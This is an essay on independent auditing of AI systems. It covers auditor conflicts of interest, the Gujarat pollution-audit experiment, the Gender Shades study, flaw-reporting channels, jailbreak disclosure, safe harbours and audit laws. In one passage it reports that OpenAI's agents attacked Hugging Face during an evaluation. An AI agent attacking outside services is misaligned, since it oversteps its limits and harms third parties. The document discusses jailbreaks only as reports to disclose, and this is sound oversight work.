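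METR had reasons to be gentle, and Arena may too, because it earns money from some of the developers it ranks. Other outsiders have reasons to be harsh. Donors who fear dangerous AI may give more to an organisation that finds it. Cohere's researchers criticised a ranking in which their employer competes, and Spanish taxi associations helped plan an audit of Uber. Journalists and academics need results that people want to read, so they may never publish an audit that finds nothing wrong, which makes systems look worse on average than they are.

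An owner's interests can influence which measure it chooses, even when every number is correct. In 2016 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. Among people in one Florida county who were not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica called the program biased against black people. Northpointe, which owned COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one reoffended.

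Each side had chosen the measure that supported its case. Mathematicians then showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can generally satisfy both standards of fairness. ProPublica had published its data and code, so Northpointe and independent researchers could check its calculations, but Northpointe kept the formula behind its scores secret.

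## Arrangements that protect auditors and move owners to act

Employers in New York choose and pay the firms that audit their hiring tools. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their pollution auditors, until the state's regulator agreed to try an alternative on about half of the factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which is probably the best evidence on how much an auditor's report depends on who hires the auditor.

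### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But many were evidently skipping measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while collecting and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind.

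The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
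- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported fewer readings as within the limit at plants under the new one, so the change didn't come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment.

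About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

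The improvement was mostly in wastewater and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This fits the way the regulator punished plants, since honest reports put mainly the worst polluters at risk of punishment. When its inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than one case in ten. It did so in over seven cases in ten when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

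The researchers introduced the new rules together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have helped, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still skip the measurements.

### What carries over to AI

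New York could copy most of this for hiring tools. The city could charge each employer a fee, use the fees to pay auditors, and assign the auditors at random. A second auditor could then recalculate some of the impact ratios from the same hiring records. But these changes wouldn't reach employers who decide that the law doesn't cover them. In Gujarat, about three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the new system didn't significantly change that share.

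The method would be harder to apply to the developers of the most capable AI models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but few organisations can audit a large AI model in depth. Each also needs time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

Back-checks also depend on two people being able to measure the same thing. Two laboratories can test the same wastewater outlet for the same chemical, but two AI auditors may define harm differently, and the model may change between their tests. Paying auditors to agree with a colleague could also penalize one who finds something new. Back-checks would therefore work best for a settled measure, such as a fairness gap, on a saved version of the system. A regulator could test how well auditors find unknown faults by secretly planting one in a test copy and seeing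 who reports it.

Honest reports also need consequences. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, while New York relies on small fines.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of leading AI developers disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat's experience suggests that changing how auditors are paid should come first, because its auditors misreported pollution despite the rotation rule and the threat of losing their certificates.

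### Naming companies in public

An auditor without a regulator's backing can still put pressure on owners by naming them publicly. In May 2017, for their study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photo. They used pictures of members of parliament, and all three products did worst on women with darker skin. In December they sent the companies the results without naming any of them in the paper, and in February 2018 they published the names.

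In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. The table shows the gap in error rates between each product's worst and best groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
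| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The blanks in the table are a serious weakness, because Amazon and Kairos may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had commented publicly on the subject, so the two weren't chosen at random. The named companies may have been planning updates anyway. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results, which is quick for a company starting from nothing.

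Still, IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so the audit probably had some influence on them. Error rates for their products and Megvii's fell most for darker-skinned women, by 18 to 30 percentage points. The rates for lighter-skinned men barely changed, but they were already close to zero.

The companies could also have tuned their software to the test. The researchers hadn't shared the photos, but the original paper gave enough information to rebuild the set. IBM made its own version of the test and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17%.

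A company can also improve its results on one task without fixing problems in others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs, most of the industry, on whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A company named for a particular fault has a strong reason to fix it but little reason to look for related ones.

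### Reporting a flaw to its owner

Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies about seven weeks' notice before naming them. They borrowed this practice from computer security, where researchers report a weakness privately and publish it once the company has had time to fix it. Many AI companies aren't ready to receive such reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks.

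Where reporting channels exist, they are often confusing. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about these systems. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, but most collected only the model's name to identify the system. A developer also needs to know which version failed and whether the person used the website, the API or another company's product. There is little sign that developers pass reports on to competitors, so someone who finds a trick that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five forms.

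Longpre and some of the same colleagues had proposed three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025): standard reports, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a way to share reports among all the companies affected. FLARE-AI is a web form that implements the standard reports and the sharing. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even when it is kept as evidence, so the form refuses reports that involve it and explains which authorities to contact.

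Everyone else fills in at least six fields and can then send the report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. The site keeps no copy by default. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and security researchers tested early versions on flaws they had already found. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

The main developers' own channels differ in what they accept and what they let people publish. Longpre and colleagues checked the first four in the table between July 2025 and January 2026. The last row is based on Gleave's article about jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

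| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security form | Security flaws | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Security flaws, including some attacks made through prompts | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's security form | Security flaws | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Content that breaks its policies | No | No |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties | Jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | No, participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement | Only with the company's consent |

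OpenAI also runs a Safety Bug Bounty for risks of abuse that don't count as security flaws. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, says OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Even with FAR.AI's contacts with developers, he and his co-authors found that companies disputed how serious a flaw was, set their own timetable for fixing it and didn't guarantee that they would act. A volunteer with no contacts would probably get less attention.

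### A promise not to sue

People who report flaws may also need protection from the company. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith. According to the Federation of American Scientists, leading companies' terms of service prohibited research on safety and trustworthiness, so anyone who did it risked a ban or a lawsuit.

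In 2024, OpenAI offered security researchers a safe harbour if they used their own accounts, tested only the systems on its list and kept their findings confidential until OpenAI agreed to release them, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Confidentiality makes sense for a flaw that lets strangers read customers' conversations, but less sense for a finding of discrimination, which gives attackers nothing to exploit and which the people affected need to know about.

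A company's promise also binds only that company, so a prosecutor, or another firm whose service the researcher used, could still take legal action. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lawmakers as well as developers to create safe harbours. These would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and victims of real damage could still claim compensation.

### Audits required by law

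Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must undergo an audit every year and give researchers data. The platform picks and pays the auditor, so these are contracted audits, although the act calls them independent. The act forbids fees that depend on the result, and an auditor can't serve the same platform for more than ten years. The European Commission gets the full report, and the platform must publish it but can remove confidential parts. The platform must also follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it didn't.

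In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors were professional services firms that used ISAE 3000, a general standard from the accounting profession. They inspected documents and settings, interviewed managers, watched staff carry out procedures and sometimes repeated a procedure themselves.

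Reviewing written policies and processes works for a company's accounts, because an approval process that works today will probably work tomorrow. A written policy is much weaker evidence of what a constantly changing recommendation algorithm shows people. Researchers found that auditors used inconsistent methods to check the same legal duties and often lacked technical depth. The inconsistency is partly due to the law, which requires explanations in "plain and intelligible language" but doesn't define that phrase, so each platform and auditor can choose a different test.

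Solarova and colleagues want auditors to use test accounts as well, as some of the group did on TikTok. They develop such tests, so they have a professional interest in this remedy. Their criticism doesn't depend on that interest, because a platform could have a fully documented ban on profiling children and still show a 16-year-old ads based on profiling.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI (the most capable models). The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Their value will depend heavily on the details that mattered in Gujarat. If developers choose and pay the auditors, as platforms do in Europe, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient, and others will find it hard to notice leniency if the public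 sees only a summary.

Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and allow the government to block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

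The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers presumably wouldn't choose or pay these evaluators, which would remove the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied. The public would still rely on the regulator to publish what the evaluators found. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could still go ahead.

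Legal reporting duties can also miss important events because of how lawmakers define what must be reported. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the law didn't require the company to report it.

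### Who sets the standards for auditors

Several bodies set standards for parts of this work. The European Commission's rules for audits under the Digital Services Act require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but leave much to the auditor's judgement. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The International Organization for Standardization is developing a standard for reporting AI incidents.

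In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling for a programme to accredit auditors of frontier AI, with different grades and specialities. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The government would approve its standards. Audit reports would state one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors would rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The researchers say the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Some of the researchers work for organisations that test AI models, so they would have a stake in who qualifies.

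Accreditation could shut out community groups, which rarely have money for certification fees or staff to keep the necessary records. Even researchers at two Dutch universities failed to get TikTok's data under Article 40, partly because of paperwork. A safe harbour only for auditors who follow established practice could have a similar effect, because a shopper who asks friends to check an odd price probably can't show which procedure they followed, as a professional firm can.

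Regulators could avoid much of this by requiring accreditation only for people who see confidential material or write legally mandated audits. Anyone could still test a service through its public website. Community groups could also have a formal way to start an audit. Raji and colleagues observe in *Outsider Oversight* that public inspections in other fields often begin with a complaint. For instance, a tenants' group could submit its evidence about a letting chatbot, and an accredited auditor would have to investigate.

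### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

One reasonable objection companies have to more auditing is its cost. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new audit system cost an extra $1,300 or so per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, where the harms are harder to price. In METR's investigation, the use of OpenAI's model alone was worth about $400,000, which a large developer can afford but a start-up can't. That is a good reason to limit the most demanding audits to large developers, as Illinois does, and to use cheaper tests for everyone else.

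Security is a harder problem. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but a report sent to a dozen organisations could leak from any of them. A dangerous flaw should therefore be reported first to the developers who can fix it, and later to public databases. For audits inside a company, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

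Developers also worry about trade secrets, though companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. If a developer still refuses to share the model's internal values, Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor could bargain for more queries or computing power instead. In their experiments, access to the model mattered more for finding doctored answers than for measuring a fairness gap, so this trade would better suit an auditor measuring fairness.

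The best-supported objection is that audits turn into box-ticking. Companies can also use a narrow test to draw attention away from other problems. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a face recognition company that claimed perfect accuracy for every demographic group under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal challenges over how the company had collected people's photos.

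Auditors can resist this if they choose their own measures, check how the system behaves as well as what its documents promise, and withdraw a conclusion when the system changes. Someone also has to check the auditors. Gujarat's plants had been filing audit reports for more than a decade before the engineering colleges remeasured the pollution.
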